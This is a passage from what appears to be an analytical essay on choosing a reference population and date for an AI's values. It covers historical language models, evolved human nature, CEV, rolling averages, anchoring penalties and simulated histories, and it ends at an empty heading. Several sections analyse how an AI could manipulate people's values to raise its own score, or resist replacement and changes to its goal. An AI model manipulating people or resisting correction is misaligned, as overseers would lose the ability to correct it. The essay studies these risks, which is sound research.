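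Luo and colleagues also asked five historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. To meet the strict standard, a model had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail. A separate AI model from Google marked the answers. For models with several versions, the table shows the version that did best by the strict standard.

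| Model | Text it learned from | Earlier events known (strict) | Earlier events known (relaxed) | Later events known (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | English to 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | English to 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | British English, 1837–1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London texts, 1800–1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

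A low figure in the last column is weak evidence of a clean cut-off if the model recalls few events from any period. TypewriterLM gave correct information about only a fifth of the events its training text should cover. If it recalls later events just as rarely when they are in that text, its 0.6% suggests that the text covers about 3% of them. TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect record is almost no evidence of a clean cut-off.

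Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks. TypewriterLM stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Their collection included a later volume of a series on American mineral resources that described the new country but was dated 1882, the year the series began. An earlier version of TypewriterLM produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Talkie described the New Deal and named the American president of 1936, and TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google".

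Leaked values are much harder to spot than the Czechoslovakia leak, which anyone can recognise because historians know when the country was founded. If a 1913 model produces the claim that a wife should keep her own wages, the source may be a stray later text or a suffragist of 1910, and no dated list of opinions exists to check it against. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss later social values, the kind of leak that matters most for an AI that learns values.

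Later values can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. A model trained only on old books continues a text instead of answering questions, so it needs examples of good answers. GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern AI had written. Talkie's makers took their examples from old reference works but then used feedback from modern AI. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer only if its content words came from a single source passage written before 1913. But modern models wrote questions for the first set of answers and helped choose which answers to keep, so present-day taste still had some influence over which Edwardian opinions became examples.

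Even a perfect cut-off wouldn't give the values of a single year. TypewriterLM learned mainly from nineteenth-century texts, and when asked what a coach is, it describes a vehicle with two horses. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) makes the same point about Talkie, where 1930 is only the latest date in the training data. A designer who wanted the values of 1913 would get the opinions of several generations of authors, most of whom had died by then. SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes Ranke-4B's models as "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their time, but textual culture is narrower than what people valued.

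### Checking a reconstruction

The census comparison supports using embeddings to measure who did which job in the United States, and the surprise test supports the cut-off dates. Neither shows that a model's moral answers match those of a past population. The most encouraging comparison with people's own answers involves living people. In a study Varnum described to Scientific American, ChatGPT simulated the participants in 70 large survey experiments, and the results correlated at about 0.9 with the real ones. But ChatGPT was trained on a great deal of text by people like those participants. A correlation also ignores scale, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every simulated effect were twice the size of the real one.

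In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with Talkie that measured modern opinion. The 240 participants talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and then guessed how it would judge morally contested situations. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. *Time Machine Experiments* states that talking to a historical model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. It also notes that no available comparison model differs from a historical one only in its cut-off date. Talkie, for instance, is much smaller than GPT-5.5 and worse at keeping up a long conversation.

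For recent periods, researchers could use polls to test whether a model trained on a period's texts has learned the public's values. George Gallup began regular polling in the United States in 1935. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people, and by 2021 the figure was 94%. A model trained only on texts from before 1958 should estimate approval at about 4%. If it estimated 30%, either later values had leaked into its training data or the writers it learned from held different views from the public.

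Early polls also have gaps, because Gallup wanted to predict elections and interviewed too few women, black people and Southerners. Copyright is another obstacle. Willison (2026) notes that Talkie's base model learned only from text that is out of copyright in the United States, where the cutoff is now the start of 1931, a few years before polling began. Researchers could start with the 1939 and 1946 versions of Ranke-4B, which reach into the polling years.

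Passing such a test would justify some confidence in reconstructions of mid-century America, where nearly all adults could read and newspapers competed for readers. It would provide little evidence about the accuracy of reconstructions of Roman Egypt or Mughal India, where most people never wrote anything and few authors wrote for them.

For earlier periods, researchers can withhold some documents, train a model on the rest and check how well it predicts the withheld ones. The choice of documents matters, because if they withhold one letter in ten at random, the model still learns from the same sort of letter-writer and may do well for that reason alone. In a harder test, researchers would withhold everything women wrote before 1800, have the model predict what women thought about marriage, and compare its answers with the withheld texts. If the model failed, nobody should trust it on groups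 that left no writing at all, and even a success would apply only to women who could write.

Archaeologists sometimes find texts that could test a model's account of people who left no writing behind. Since 1951 they have dug more than a thousand birch-bark letters out of the wet soil of Novgorod and other medieval Russian towns. Townspeople, including women, wrote them about debts, errands and marriages, and the letters survived without monks choosing which ones to copy. Researchers could train a model only on the period's chronicles and sermons, then have it predict what these townspeople cared about. If it predicted mostly piety and the letters were mostly about money, its account of people who left no writing would deserve very little weight.

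## Evolved human nature as the reference

Ice Age Americans left no texts, but many people alive today carry their genes. If some human values come from genes, and those genes have hardly changed, an AI could learn those values from living people, and they would apply to people of any period.

A designer could use evolved human nature as the reference in two ways. A hunter-gatherer reference uses the values people would have if they grew up in small foraging bands, the conditions humans evolved for. A genetic reference uses only the part of people's values that comes from their genes, whatever their upbringing.

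### Growing up in a foraging band

Every upbringing shapes values, so a designer who wants "unmodified" human values has to say which upbringing counts as unmodified. Excluding cruelty and indoctrination still leaves many possibilities. French and American parents, for example, can be equally kind and raise children with very different attitudes to food. An upbringing in a foraging band is the least arbitrary choice, because our ancestors' instincts evolved to suit life in one.

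But foragers don't share a single set of values, as the contrast between the Hadza and the slave-owning peoples of the Pacific Northwest shows. Experiments reported in 2001 by Joseph Henrich and colleagues also found differences in how people in 15 small-scale societies played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The Aché of Paraguay, also traditionally foragers, offered about half on average, while the Hadza offered between a quarter and two-fifths, depending on the size of their camp.

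People raised this way would also know nothing about courts, vaccines or copied minds. The AI could teach them, but then they would no longer have had a forager's upbringing. No one can interview a forager from 100,000 years ago, and living foragers are an imperfect substitute because they trade with farmers and deal with governments. The AI would therefore have to estimate the values of people who never existed, as it would with a no-AI baseline.

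### Keeping only what genes supply

The genetic reference avoids choosing an upbringing by leaving out whatever upbringing adds. Its main attraction is that the date would hardly matter. According to this argument, the genes behind people's moral and aesthetic instincts, such as approval of happy children and gardens, have changed little since our species appeared some 300,000 years ago. The AI could therefore take those instincts as they are now or average them over everyone who has ever lived, with nearly the same result.

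*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes defining human values as the evolved adaptations behind people's preferences about outcomes. AI systems would work out the details by advancing evolutionary psychology. The essay concedes that much of the field currently consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test.

It also concedes that human instincts give only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose an AI compares three futures. Everyone dies in the first, people live under strong individual rights in the second, and the group's needs usually come before the individual's in the third. Instinct ranks both societies far above extinction, but may not rank either above the other. The AI still has to choose between them, so the designer needs another source of values for most political questions.

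The ranking may also depend on circumstances. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author suggests that if people who grow up in dangerous times reliably care more about group cohesion, then the evolved value is the whole rule, including how it varies with danger. That is sensible, but it makes upbringing matter again, because an AI that can make childhood safer or more dangerous can also choose which half of the rule applies.

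Some instincts, such as the love of sugar and fat, no longer suit people's surroundings. For these cases the essay falls back on something like CEV, except that the extrapolated people would also be "more evolved". So its approach still needs extrapolation, though from a different starting point.

### Moral rules that societies share

If genes supply part of morality, some moral rules should appear almost everywhere. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this by searching anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies around the world for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. In 961 of 962 cases, people considered the behaviour good. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where stealing openly could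 win admiration because it showed dominance. In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used word counts to extend the search to 196 more societies, and again found most of the seven values in most of them.

This is good evidence that some moral rules are very widespread, but weaker evidence that they are genetic. Any group that wants to stay together has a reason to discourage theft, so many societies could have arrived at the same rule independently, much as many invented pottery.

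The rules also do not settle the hardest questions. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can both respect property but disagree about whether a person can be property. One of the seven rules is deference to superiors, so an AI that followed them all would support hierarchy as well as kindness.

The list includes little about how to treat strangers. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that evolved fairness covers every member of one's society, and that global trade has made all of humanity one society. A commenter objects that concern for everyone is a late and unusual development, and that values drawn from evolution would favour one's own tribe. Curry's results fit the commenter's view better, since they show that people everywhere approve of helping their group, but not how large people think that group is.

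### Separating inherited values from learned ones

To use the genetic reference, an AI would have to separate the inherited part of people's values from the learned part. Twin studies seem to offer a way, because identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the correlation between twins' scores for political conservatism is 0.6 for identical pairs and 0.4 for fraternal pairs. The standard estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 0.4, which is typical for political values. In a 2015 review covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, Tinca Polderman and colleagues found an average heritability of 0.49.

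*The heritability of human values* uses such results to argue against theories that people start with a few crude drives and learn nearly everything else. One commenter agreed that values are largely genetic but objected that heritability can't support the essay's conclusions.

The commenter has a point, because heritability measures how much of the *difference* between people in a particular population is due to genes. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, but most people with one leg lost the other through injury or illness, so the heritability of having two legs is close to zero. In the same way, if every human inherited the same love of their children, twin studies would find no heritability. Twin studies therefore can't detect values that everyone inherits, which are the ones the genetic reference depends on most.

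Twin studies also don't explain differences between cultures. Suppose respect for authority has a heritability of 0.4 in each of two countries, and people average 3 out of 10 on a scale of it in one country and 8 in the other. Schooling could still account for the whole gap.

Researchers also disagree about how genes influence values. On one view, genes build simple reward circuits, and people form values as they learn what activates those circuits. Its defenders argue that genes can't directly make people fear death, because each brain has to learn the concept of death and won't store it in a predictable place. A critic replies that genes build hearts and eyes without a plan of the finished organ, since natural selection keeps whatever variants work. The defenders accept that genes may explain about half the variation in people's values, so high heritability doesn't settle the dispute.

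If the defenders are right, the genetic reference might contain little more than a liking for sweetness, warmth and company, and it would exclude honesty along with everything else people learn. Even if the critic is right, inherited dispositions may become values only through learning. Similarly, children inherit the ability to learn a language, but if an AI removed everything they had learned, no language would remain.

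### How much the gene pool has changed

Ancient DNA lets researchers check how stable human genes have been. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether each of nearly 10 million gene variants became consistently more or less common over time in a way that ancestry didn't explain, which would suggest that natural selection was favouring or removing it. They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%.

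At these places, the median strength of selection was just under 1%. Suppose a variant leaves 1% more copies than its alternative in each generation. Over 10,000 years, or about 350 generations, the ratio of its copies to the alternative's grows by a factor of 1.01³⁵⁰ ≈ 33, enough to take the variant from 3% of the population's copies of the gene to 50%. So 10,000 years is long enough for selection to change a gene pool substantially.

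Most of the selection that Akbari and colleagues could interpret had little to do with the mind. The selected variants were roughly three to eight times as likely as comparable ones to affect blood, immunity and inflammation, but the researchers did not detect a higher likelihood of affecting mental or behavioural traits. This supports the claim that inherited values have been stable.

Another of their results weakens the claim. A trait such as height depends on thousands of genetic variants, so researchers add up the variants' small effects into a score that predicts the trait. Some of these scores changed by about one standard deviation. For example, predicted schizophrenia fell and predicted cognitive performance rose. After a rise of that size, someone with an average score in the earlier population would score below about 84% of people today. Akbari and colleagues caution that the scores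 come from people in industrial societies, and nobody knows what these variants did for people in the past.

Other studies also give mixed results. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* found that, in a sample of 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, a score for general cognition had risen while one related to language had stayed the same. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on variants linked to dyslexia over 15,000 years. All these tests are indirect, because none of the scores measures fairness, loyalty or love of children.

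A gene pool can also change without selection. The Brighter Side of News' *Natural selection is accelerating, massive DNA study finds* reports the Akbari group's estimate that directional selection caused only about 2% of the changes in gene frequency. Migration, mixing and chance caused most of the rest. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, based on more than 1,600 ancient genomes, found that variants that raise the risk of mood-related conditions are especially common in ancestry from Neolithic farmers, so the arrival of farmers may have changed a region's inherited temperament. Migration affects the average for the whole species less because it mostly moves existing variants from place to place, but it can change that average if some groups leave many more descendants than others.

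Much less evidence exists for the rest of the world. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) looked for selection in 7,244 people from five regions. They found 24 signals in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in South Asia or Africa. The signals with a known function mostly concerned diet, skin colour and immunity. The lack of signals in Africa is weak evidence of stability, because the method was least sensitive there. Even in Europe, it would have detected only about half of the variants with a 2% advantage. Colbran and colleagues also found that selection had kept women's waist-to-hip ratio near a stable optimum across populations. A defender of the genetic reference would need a similar result for values. In The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*,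 David Reich, who co-wrote the Akbari study, asks how far East Asia, East Africa and the Americas show similar patterns.

The DNA in the Akbari study covers only the last 6% of our species' 300,000 years. This gap matters less for an average over everyone who has ever lived, because the Population Reference Bureau's figures imply that only about 8% of people were born before 8000 BCE. On present evidence, the genetic reference probably depends much less on its date than any reference that includes culture. American opinion on marriage between black and white people, for example, reversed within a lifetime, far too quickly for genetic change to explain it.

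### When people can edit their own genes

Genetic engineering might change the human gene pool in two generations as much as natural selection would in thousands of years. Suppose psychopathy, which affects perhaps 2–4% of people, turns out to be mainly genetic, and parents can have the responsible variants replaced in their newborn children. Most people would probably welcome this, since psychopaths do a great deal of harm. Within a few decades there would be almost no psychopaths left. An AI that used the gene pool of the time would then stop counting their values, while one that used the gene pool of 2026 would keep counting them.

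So the designer still has to choose a date. Today's gene pool would be the obvious choice, and like any snapshot it would protect the AI's goal from later changes in people. But it would also preserve dispositions that people may have good reason to remove, such as the readiness to see wartime enemies as less than human. The AI might also serve later people badly. For example, if they had edited out the love of gardens, the AI would still count gardens as a benefit to them.

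### Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a value

Evolution favoured whatever helped people's ancestors leave descendants, so a stable inherited value isn't necessarily a good one. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the worry with an example about a pill. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill. On this argument, people aren't justified in holding a value that selection shaped, because selection doesn't track moral truth.

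Some of these arguments are local and target particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Others use the same approach against retribution and against favouring one's own species. Global arguments, such as those of Richard Joyce and Sharon Street, target morality as a whole. Dale and Saad consider these arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs.

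Local arguments can affect who belongs to the reference population. Suppose people want to exclude digital minds because their ancestors only ever cooperated with other living things. Dale and Saad suggest that a local argument might well debunk this exclusion. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. It holds that moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, so extending it to an AI that people built is a mistake, though a human mind copied onto a computer would still count. But why concern evolved doesn't determine who deserves it. People's concern for strangers on other continents also goes beyond anything their ancestors needed.

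Critics have answered debunking arguments in several ways:

- The arguments may prove too much, because evolution also shaped the abilities behind people's other beliefs. A debunker can answer that seeing a lion where it really was helped people survive, whereas it is unclear how knowing moral truths would have helped.
- A third factor may link evolution to moral truth. If survival is generally good, and selection led people to value what helps them survive, then many of their values will be roughly right. But this relies on the belief that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question.
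- Moral truths may depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. Street favours a view of this kind, called constructivism, on which a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral truths.

Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism gives complete protection. Suppose a man believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up that belief if he reflected with full information, including how the belief evolved. If moral truth is whatever survives such reflection, his belief is false even by the constructivist's standard.

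Debunking arguments weaken the genetic reference less than they seem to, because many inherited values aren't beliefs about morality. A woman who enjoys gardens because her ancestors did well in green places isn't mistaken, and an AI can give her a garden without deciding whether gardens are objectively good. The arguments matter more for judgments about who deserves punishment or whose suffering counts. They also apply to learned values, since conquest and fashion are no better than natural selection at tracking moral truth.

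An AI could use debunking arguments to filter the inherited values it learns, but it might remove too much. Dale and Saad give the example of an argument that traces prejudice against animals to tribal instincts. An AI that accepted this argument might also discard everything else those instincts support, perhaps including the special importance of friends and family. Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little in response to such arguments, and that people be able to correct these systems, because a powerful AI that wrongly abandons a value could cause a catastrophe before anyone can correct the mistake.

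## Reference points that move after the AI is switched on

If an AI with a fixed reference adopts a mistaken value, nobody can remove it later. A designer could instead let the reference change for as long as the AI runs. But then the AI helps form the values it will later follow, like the AI doctor that could gain by talking its patient out of minding pain. A moving reference therefore needs some limit on how the AI can change it.

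### A procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky meant CEV's population and rules only as a starting point. He calls CEV an "initial dynamic", whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". The extrapolated wishes of the people alive at launch include what program they would want the AI to run. The AI replaces itself with that program, which can be replaced in turn. The new program might extrapolate wishes better or cover a larger population. People might also prefer a constitution, or no AI at all.

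This gives the programmers room for error. Someone who builds an AI around four great moral principles can't fix it if one of them turns out to be wrong, and Yudkowsky didn't want humanity to spend eternity wishing the programmers had done something differently. Under CEV, the AI would try to predict such regrets, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". The first version still has to be good, because a procedure that is wrong about what people want will also be wrong about which procedure they would want instead.

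An AI would normally resist being replaced. Armstrong points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent's existing values affect how willing it is to accept new ones. He shows that designers can fully solve this problem for an agent that assigns probabilities to possible utility functions, but thinks that design may be too restrictive. CEV makes replacement part of the goal, so an AI that installs the second version is doing what the first version requires.

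The AI has little influence over the first replacement if the choice depends only on minds that existed before launch. It could have more influence over later ones. Yudkowsky expects people's actual votes to come to match their extrapolated wishes as they become wiser, until a direct vote can decide. By then, voters will have lived with the AI for years, and it could gain by swaying them. He thinks the AI shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, so that they work out their own philosophies. That rules out a propaganda campaign, but the AI's other actions could still influence voters.

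People who can rewrite the rules can also make some of them permanent. Yudkowsky guesses that CEV's successor will contain a Bill of Rights, perhaps one that binds every later system even if people change their minds. He refuses to write one himself because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. If a permanent Bill of Rights did emerge, later generations would be locked into it, and the programmers would have made that possible without choosing the rights it contains.

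*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* repeats a claim that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, but his own remark in the essay is narrower. He had first written as if CEV also described a good world to live in, where people settle disagreements by compromise. Two days later he saw that this could trap people in the starting procedure, because they would have to compromise even on how to end compromise. He therefore wanted agreement strong enough to rewrite the procedure completely.

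### Why the starting procedure is collective

In an individual procedure, the AI would carry out each person's extrapolated wishes for their own life. This seems to protect minorities better than letting the majority's wishes set the rules for everyone. Yudkowsky thinks an individual procedure might be a good final arrangement but a bad first one. Under a collective procedure, the majority can decide that everyone should live by their own wishes from then on, and the AI will make the change.

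An individual procedure can't become collective in the same way, so he calls the step from collective to individual "a one-way hatch". The programmers of an individual procedure must decide who counts as an individual, what belongs to each person and how people may affect one another. No individual's wishes can change those rules for everyone, so any mistake in them is permanent.

People could still try to change the rules by unanimous agreement. But if only one person in a million refused, there would be about 8,000 refusals among eight billion people. If the rules happened to allow the torture of artificial people, humanity couldn't ban it even if nearly everyone agreed to.

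A libertarian whose questions appear in the essay disliked the idea that a majority might coerce anyone. Yudkowsky replied that choosing libertarianism for all of humanity would also be an imposition. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to start with a procedure that allows coercion. But he wasn't sure it is, and he thought that only starting collectively left both possibilities open.

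Starting with a collective procedure can also close off possibilities. If the selfish 80% in Yudkowsky's example took away the other 20%'s vote, the 20% couldn't vote to get it back. CEV therefore keeps the majority's options open, while a minority may permanently lose rights that an individual procedure would have protected. The Last Judge could block this outcome, but only before the AI starts to act.

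### Averaging over recent years

Instead of letting people replace the whole procedure, a designer could have the AI follow a rolling average of their values. Each year the AI mixes a little of that year's values into the average:

m(t) = (1 − a) × m(t − 1) + a × v(t)

Here v(t) is a measure of people's values in year t, m(t) is the average the AI follows, and a is the weight of the newest year. If a is 0.05, the last 14 years carry about half the weight.

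A brief shift in values has little effect on this average. If people's values jump by 10 points for three years and then return, the average rises by at most 1.4 points. Steady drift, such as one point a year from the launch onwards, has much more effect.

| Years since launch | Movement in people's values | Movement in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 81.1 |
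| 200 | 200 | 181.0 |

The average falls behind at first, but the gap stops growing at 19 years of drift. Suppose the gap has settled at L years. Each year people move one year further ahead, and the update then removes a share a of the gap. So L = (1 − a)(L + 1), which gives L = (1 − a)/a, or 19 years when a is 0.05. From then on, the average moves as fast as people do. Setting a to 0.01 lengthens the lag to 99 years, but the average still drifts. Even an average that gives equal weight to every year since launch keeps moving without limit, at half of people's speed.

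Averaging also does little to stop a patient AI from manipulating people. If the AI changed their values permanently, the average would reflect 5% of the change after one year and 95% within 60 years, and a superintelligence may plan much further ahead than that. A rolling average on its own only delays the drift, but it could supplement another safeguard because it filters out fashions and gives people time to notice a change they dislike.

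### Changes that each generation approves

Delay is enough if values eventually settle somewhere good. *What's Your P(weird)*, a post on LessWrong, describes a future in which they don't. Each generation approves of its own small changes, a well-aligned AI helps make them, and people today would reject the result even on reflection. The post puts the chance of this at roughly 50%, which is a guess.

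The author doesn't expect changes in values to cancel out, because values can vary in perhaps a billion ways. A random walk along a line is certain to return to its starting point eventually. On a three-dimensional grid the chance of ever returning is about 34%, and on a billion-dimensional one it is about one in two billion. Many values rise and fall together, so the number of independent directions is probably far below a billion, but even with three, a return is unlikely.

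One commenter objected that people change their values to remove inconsistencies or because of practical pressures, so change should stop when these causes run out. The author replied that many changes are no better reasoned than changes in fashionable skirt length. Gene editing could even make a fashion hereditary. For example, a society with a craze for blue cheese might edit its children to love it.

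Another commenter expected a superintelligence to see the danger and avoid it. It could cure many diseases, improve the world by present standards, set up a system to stop people from building another superintelligence, and then switch itself off. That would end the AI's influence, but the system it left behind would need a permanent goal, and people could still edit their genes. *What's Your P(weird)* also argues that an AI that follows the people of each period has no reason to prefer the views of those who first built it, unless its designers include that preference in its goal.

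### Pulling values back towards the starting point

One option is for the AI to follow people's current values, with a penalty that grows as those values move away from a snapshot taken just before superintelligence.

A simple model shows why an anchor can do more than an average. Suppose values change at random, and each step adds 1 to the variance. After 100 steps, the typical distance from the start is √100 = 10. Now suppose something pulls values 10% of the way back toward the start before each new step. The variance V settles where V = 0.9²V + 1, which gives V = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3 and a typical distance of 2.3. After 10,000 steps, unanchored values are typically 100 away from the start, while anchored values are still about 2.3 away. The pull also limits steady drift, so if people's values are pushed one unit in the same direction at every step, they settle ten units from the start.

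The model assumes independent steps of equal size and a pull of constant strength. New technology could make the steps larger. If they were ten times as large, the typical distance would rise to 23.

The model also assumes that something pulls people's values back, and that would have to be the AI. Suppose people in 2150 have values 10 units from the snapshot and rate their lives at 90. With a penalty of 2 points per unit, the AI scores 70. If a campaign to restore the old values took 5 points off the score and left people just as satisfied, the AI would score 85. It would therefore run the campaign, even though the penalty was meant to limit its influence over people's values.

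The designer could instead apply the pull only to the AI's reference, not to people's values. But if people's values moved 100 units from the snapshot while the reference stayed within ten, the AI would be serving values that hardly anyone still held. A mixture of three-quarters current values and one-quarter snapshot would suit people better, but it would move 75 units when their values moved 100, and it would keep moving as they did.

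Nobody has shown how to measure the distance between the values of two periods. An AI could compare how people in each period answer the same moral questions and calculate the share of answers that differ, weighted by importance. But someone has to choose the questions and the weights, and a question's importance may change over time. People may regard the marriage of copied minds as a curiosity in 2028 but as central to family life in 2150. ProgressGym's comparison of 19 scores is a crude measure of this kind, and even the models of distant centuries came out as similar.

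Nobody has shown how to set the size of the penalty either. To compare settings, designers would have to predict how societies with a superintelligence would develop under each one.

A bad setting would also be hard to correct, because the penalty is part of the AI's goal and the AI would oppose changing it. An agent like Armstrong's indifferent one might not resist, but it would also have no reason to advise people on whether to make the change. The decision to loosen the penalty would also fall to the later generations whose values it was meant to restrain.

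Even a perfect measure of how far values have moved would not show why they moved. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI shouldn't prevent legitimate changes in values, but a penalty based on distance would penalize the end of a cruel practice as heavily as an equally large change caused by propaganda.

### Comparing many possible histories

Simulating other versions of history could provide a check that isn't tied to one date. The AI would start from the world just before superintelligence, make small random changes, such as who catches a train, and simulate how each version develops. It would discard the histories in which humanity dies out or loses control of its future. The simulated people in the remaining histories would then rank the values of all the histories, and the real society would try to stay among the histories whose values rank highly.

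People in most histories would probably rank their own first, but these votes roughly cancel out. Suppose three histories end up at 0, 4 and 10 on a scale of values, and people think less of another history the further it is from their own. The total distance from all three is 14 for the first, 10 for the second and 16 for the third, so the middle one ranks highest. This reference can move. If people in nearly every history come to accept copied minds as persons, the real society can too. But if a charismatic preacher or a manipulative AI changed values in only one history, people in the others would rank that history low.

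The ranking favours what is common, which may not be what is best. If someone had started such histories in 1700 and run them for fifty years, slavery would probably have survived in nearly all of them, and a society that had abolished it early would have ranked near the bottom.

The AI couldn't predict any history exactly, but it would need only the general range of outcomes, just as scientists can describe a region's climate without predicting rain on a particular day. Small errors would act as extra random variation unless they were all in the same direction. But if the simulation underestimated the appeal of religion, it would do so in every history, so averaging wouldn't correct the mistake.

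The AI would mostly be simulating societies with less computing power than its own, which helps, but the simulations could still require an enormous amount of computation. Suppose computing power doubles every two years, and simulating a society's AI systems takes as much computation as running them. All the computation up to the present then equals about 2.9 years at the current rate. Simulating a thousand histories in full would take about 2,900 years of the whole society's current capacity. Stopping each one ten years before the present would reduce this to about 90 years, but would leave out the most recent changes. Rougher simulations would need less computation but be less reliable.

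Yudkowsky considers whether a simulation detailed enough to predict a person would itself be a person. If so, a thousand simulated histories with eight billion people each would contain eight trillion people, some of them in worlds that the AI discards because they end in catastrophe. He also warns that requiring the simulations to lack consciousness might bias the predictions.

If comparing histories is a good idea, the simulated societies will probably do it too. They would all move towards the same middle, and their agreement would stop being independent evidence. The designer could assume that the simulated societies don't compare histories, but then they might drift so far apart that their opinions of one another would be little help. Tying them loosely together would require another penalty of unknown strength.

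### Letting only some changes count

A compromise between following people's values as they change and anchoring them uses evolution to decide which changes count. The AI serves people's current values, but ignores changes caused by addiction, trauma or deliberate deception. If those values favour neither of two options, it picks the one that better suits people's evolved instincts. Changes from brain implants don't count, and genetic changes to people's values count only if the altered people could survive with stone-age tools in some natural environment about as well as a species that had evolved to live there.

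Unlike a snapshot of today's gene pool, this rule allows some genetic change. Suppose people want to lose the tendency to dehumanise enemies in war. If they removed it completely, a tribe that still had it could defeat them, so the change wouldn't count. They could instead limit it to enemies who had dehumanised others first. They could then still defend themselves, and the response would rarely occur among people who all had the new version. If people with this version could outcompete unaltered people, the change would count.

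Simply removing psychopathy would fail the test, because a psychopath who appeared in a population of trusting people would prosper. The AI would therefore have to keep giving weight to psychopaths' wishes after the last one had died, unless people had also become good at recognising and avoiding them.

One reason for the test is that people who can live without machines could rebuild after a catastrophe. Another is that natural selection ties inherited values to survival, whereas an engineer could use an implant to give someone almost any values. Excluding implants would block a powerful method of manipulation, but it would also exclude some people's sincere wishes. Some Parkinson's patients already have electrodes in their brains, and a few come to care about different things after treatment.

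Survival in the Stone Age is also a strange test of whose wishes should count. People edited for ruthless conquest might pass, while people edited to care deeply about animals might fail because they would hunt too little.

Evolved instincts may also be unable to break ties, since they leave many options unranked. A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that human values conflict so much that they are incoherent.

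The tie-break would also seldom apply. Suppose the AI could lead people to love gardens and then provide them, or lead people to love concrete and provide that. If people would rate their lives at 90 either way, the AI would choose gardens, because people's instincts favour them. But if concrete were cheaper and the saving raised its score to 90.5, there would be no tie, and the AI would choose concrete. To prevent this, the designer would have to give evolved instincts some weight in every decision, and would again have to choose how much.

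## Whether extrapolation makes the starting point irrelevant

An AI that follows extrapolated values would act on what people would value after enough learning and reflection, rather than on the opinions they hold now. Medieval peasants and the people of 2026 disagree about a great deal, but if people from every period would reach the same values this way, a designer could start from whichever population is easiest to study.

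In the example of a policy with growing support, 70% of living people support it before reflection, compared with only about 24% of everyone who has ever lived. The table shows how reflection might change these figures, all of which are invented.

| Effect of reflection | Distant past (60% of people) | Recent past (33%) | Living (7%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 70% | 24.1% |
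| All move halfway to 80% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 52.1% |
| All reach 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The living reach 80%, the recent past moves halfway there and the distant past a quarter of the way | 27.5% | 60% | 80% | 41.9% |
| The living reach 80% and both earlier periods reach 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 24.2% |

If every period moves the same fraction *f* of the way to 80%, support among everyone who has ever lived is 24.1 + 55.9*f* percent, which passes 50% when *f* is about 0.46. An AI that follows that whole group would then adopt the policy, as an AI that follows only the living already does, even though the periods would still be far from agreement.

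But people of the distant past have the furthest to go and may move the slowest. In the fourth row everyone is heading for 80%, and the policy still fails. So even if all populations would agree in the end, an AI that stops extrapolating too early gets an answer that depends on where it started.

In the last row, the starting point matters however long the AI extrapolates. The overall figure hardly changes even though support in the recent past has halved, so a steady average doesn't show that reflection left people's views unchanged.

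### Reasons to expect agreement

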